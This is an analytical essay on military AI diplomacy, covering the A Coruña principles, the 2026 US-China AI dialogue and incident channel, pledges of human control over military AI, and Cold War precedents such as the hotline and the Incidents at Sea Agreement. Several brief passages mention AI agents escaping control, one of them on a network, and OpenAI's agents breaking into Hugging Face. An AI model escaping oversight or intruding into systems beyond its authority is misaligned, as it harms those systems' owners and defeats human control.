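The A Coruña text affirms that people are responsible for AI-powered weapons and calls for clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing and training. Reuters reported that the text also encourages states to share information about how they oversee military AI "where consistent with national security". A signatory could share nothing and still comply, because each state judges what its own security requires.

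Canada, France, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine were among those that signed. Ukraine was fighting a war with drones and evidently did not think the principles would stop it from doing so.

Many other governments refused, and Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute who advised on the process, told Reuters that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Other participants said strained relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign anything jointly. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while adversaries moved ahead.

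His comparison fits a real limit on weapons better than this text. An army that already tests its software and knows who is in command gives up nothing by signing, whatever its rivals do. Governments may have feared that voluntary principles would later harden into rules. Timing may also have mattered for the United States, since Hegseth had ordered his department to move faster less than a month earlier. These explanations are partly guesswork, because the reasons Reuters reported came from participants, not from the American or Chinese governments.

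### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, three months after the United States and China had both stayed out in A Coruña. The Chinese foreign ministry said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, noted in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that China had given no date and that the United States had issued no similar statement.

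American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. China used part of the meeting to protest against American restrictions on its technology, and the two sides did not hold a second round of talks.

This time the United States and China had made more progress by the autumn. Economic officials meeting in New York discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, after which both governments announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews published both governments' wording in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and the table compares it with each side's statements from May and November.

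| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| May | No similar statement at first | A dialogue "between the two governments" |
| September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", meeting again by November, and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", meeting again in November, and a channel for "AI incidents" |
| November | People to be involved in military decisions; "joint guardrails" | AI should always remain under human control |

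The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, not just the hypothetical systems the term usually describes. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but kept using its own.

The two governments differ more over what the dialogue is for. A Chinese spokesman called it an "important pathway" for global governance of AI and said the UN should have a central role, but Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more practical agenda. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that it included AI agents that escape control, and cyber and biological weapons reaching non-state groups. Both governments can worry about these dangers without discussing their own arsenals.

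### Are military systems included?

The September statements promise a channel for incidents but do not define an incident. If the software on a Chinese naval drone failed and the drone hit an American ship, officials might use the AI channel, a military telephone line or neither.

China and the United States seem to have meant to keep the AI talks separate from military matters. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the AI channel as one of the outcomes and separately mentions that the two militaries will sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Economic officials had prepared the AI talks, and the treasury secretary, not the defence secretary, has been the main US official explaining them.

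Trump and Xi discussed military AI when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In another phrasing, he said no "major military operation" should start without a person involved.

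These promises are very different. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would break the first but not the second. If an officer launches a swarm of 500 drones that choose every target themselves, the second promise is kept because a person was involved in launching the operation, but the first is probably broken because software made the decisions that killed people. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained what counts as a major action or how anyone would monitor compliance.

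The United States and China have not published a joint text. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included the agreement. China's account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control but does not mention armed forces. China may accept Bessent's version and prefer not to publicise it. Until China confirms it publicly, the understanding is weaker than the Lima statement, which both governments put in writing.

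Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments defined which decisions people must make. He said China's army wants AI so it can act faster than its adversaries. Pausing for human approval slows it down, so a vague promise of human control will be hardest to keep during a war.

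### What had changed by December

Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a new position, as he had previously said regulation would help China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details.

It is also unclear whether the round of talks promised for November took place. In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the warning channel. He expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The Chinese report of the Shenzhen meeting and the American reports of what followed mention no formal round of the dialogue.

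Meanwhile, competition continued. On 30 September, five days after Xi left Washington, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026) in the Epoch Times. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including restrictions on computing power that Chinese organisations rent abroad. Two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to preserve human accountability and judgement as the American military adopts AI had not passed.

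Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead", but he saw no conflict with keeping a person involved in major operations, which he said had "nothing to do with competition". He has a point, since two armies can keep officers in charge and still compete over everything else. His claim that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models was weaker, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

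### Reasons for refusal

Governments often give reasons that have little to do with the technology for refusing to join talks or accept limits. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Its foreign ministry said "the responsibility fully lies with the US". Beijing could suspend an AI dialogue for the same reason, even if the agenda were harmless.

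Another common objection to arms control is that the parties start out unequal. The Chinese diplomat Fu Cong said in 2020 that China would happily join nuclear negotiations "the next day" if the United States came down to China's level. China has fewer warheads and fewer advanced chips than the United States, so it could raise a similar objection to negotiations on AI.

China has also objected to rules that make American patrols near its coast safer, because it would rather the patrols stopped. Chinese officers may see a rule that prevents collisions as permission for the patrols to continue. When the defence minister, Li Shangfu, was asked at a 2023 conference about close encounters between ships and aircraft, he told other countries to "mind your own business".

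American officials object more to outside control. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". That objection explains why the United States opposes UN rules, but not why it refused to sign a voluntary text in A Coruña that gave no international body any power.

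Governments seldom say in public that they suspect a rival of using safety talks to learn their capabilities, but the Soviet Union did say this about a related proposal. In 1955 President Eisenhower suggested that the two countries exchange military blueprints and let each other photograph their territory from the air. By Eisenhower's account, Khrushchev called the idea a plot to spy on his country. He was partly right, because photographs that reassured Washington would also have shown it what to bomb and revealed how few missiles Khrushchev had when he later boasted about them.

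The talks Bessent described could raise the same suspicion on a smaller scale. A government that explains how it tests a model for hacking skill may reveal what it expects its models to do. It may also show what it cannot yet do through the questions it asks. Chinese officials would also be hearing the request from Bessent, who says America must stay ahead. An incident channel requires much less disclosure, because a government uses it only when something has gone wrong and chooses what to include in the message.

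### What talks without limits can do

A hotline can help governments manage a crisis, even though it does not itself limit weapons or disclose anything. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments installed a direct teleprinter link the following year.

The United States and the Soviet Union first used the hotline in a crisis in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent carrier aircraft towards the ship. Soviet ships nearby might have thought the aircraft were intervening in the war. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were going to investigate the attack.

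By Fearon's reasoning, Moscow had little reason to take Johnson's word for this. But Soviet officers knew from the message what to look for, and could confirm it by watching where the aircraft went. A warning about AI would also be more useful if the other side could check it. For example, it could name the network an escaped agent was using, so that the other side could check its own computers.

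The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the American and Soviet navies signed in Moscow in May 1972, went further and changed how their forces behaved. In the 1960s the two sides' ships and aircraft had regularly harassed each other. The American destroyer *Walker* collided with two Soviet warships in two days in 1967, and a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea in 1968 after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

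Its rules covered movements and signals, and did not require either side to give up ships or explain how its weapons worked. Ships had to keep clear of each other's formations, stay at a safe distance when watching the other side, and avoid simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers. Each navy had to give notice of exercises that could endanger shipping. Officers from the two sides met every year to review incidents.

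A rule against aiming guns at the other side reduces misreading, but it also makes any violation more frightening, including an accidental one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that crews aim at the other side 1,000 times and only one of these is the start of an attack. If the rule ends 900 of the harmless cases, 100 cases remain, and the chance that any one of them is an attack rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent. That is a good reason to combine such rules with a way to explain accidents quickly.

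In *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones found that serious incidents became less frequent after the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, around 150 American and Soviet ships crowded into the Mediterranean without firing on each other. Relations between the superpowers had also improved by 1972, so the decline in incidents cannot be credited entirely to the agreement. But the annual meetings continued even when relations worsened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, which suggests that both navies found them useful.

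The agreement did not prevent every incident. A Soviet submarine collided with the carrier *Kitty Hawk* in 1984, and in 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships that had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea. The agreement worked when both sides wanted to avoid an accident, but in the Black Sea the Soviet Union used the collisions to send a message.

The United States and China have had less success with similar arrangements because China has withheld contact during disputes. The two countries signed an agreement on maritime safety consultations in 1998, but China cancelled meetings under it in 2022 after the speaker of the House of Representatives, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. His ministry said the United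 States had not created the "proper atmosphere" for dialogue.

A government may not know who sent a hostile AI agent, even if the sender was a company in its own country, whereas ship captains in the 1970s could see each other's flags. A communication channel between governments could still help if officials agreed in advance to share suspicions early rather than wait for proof. Rules closer to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement would suit physical systems better. For instance, two navies could agree to keep uncrewed vessels a fixed distance from crewed ships and to announce swarm exercises, without disclosing their software.

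Military talks between the two countries had become more regular by December 2026. Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The memorandum announced in September was still unsigned, and differing views within the American administration had slowed progress. The memorandum would strengthen communication between the two militaries and help prevent crises, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but the Chinese statement describing it was a single page with few details.
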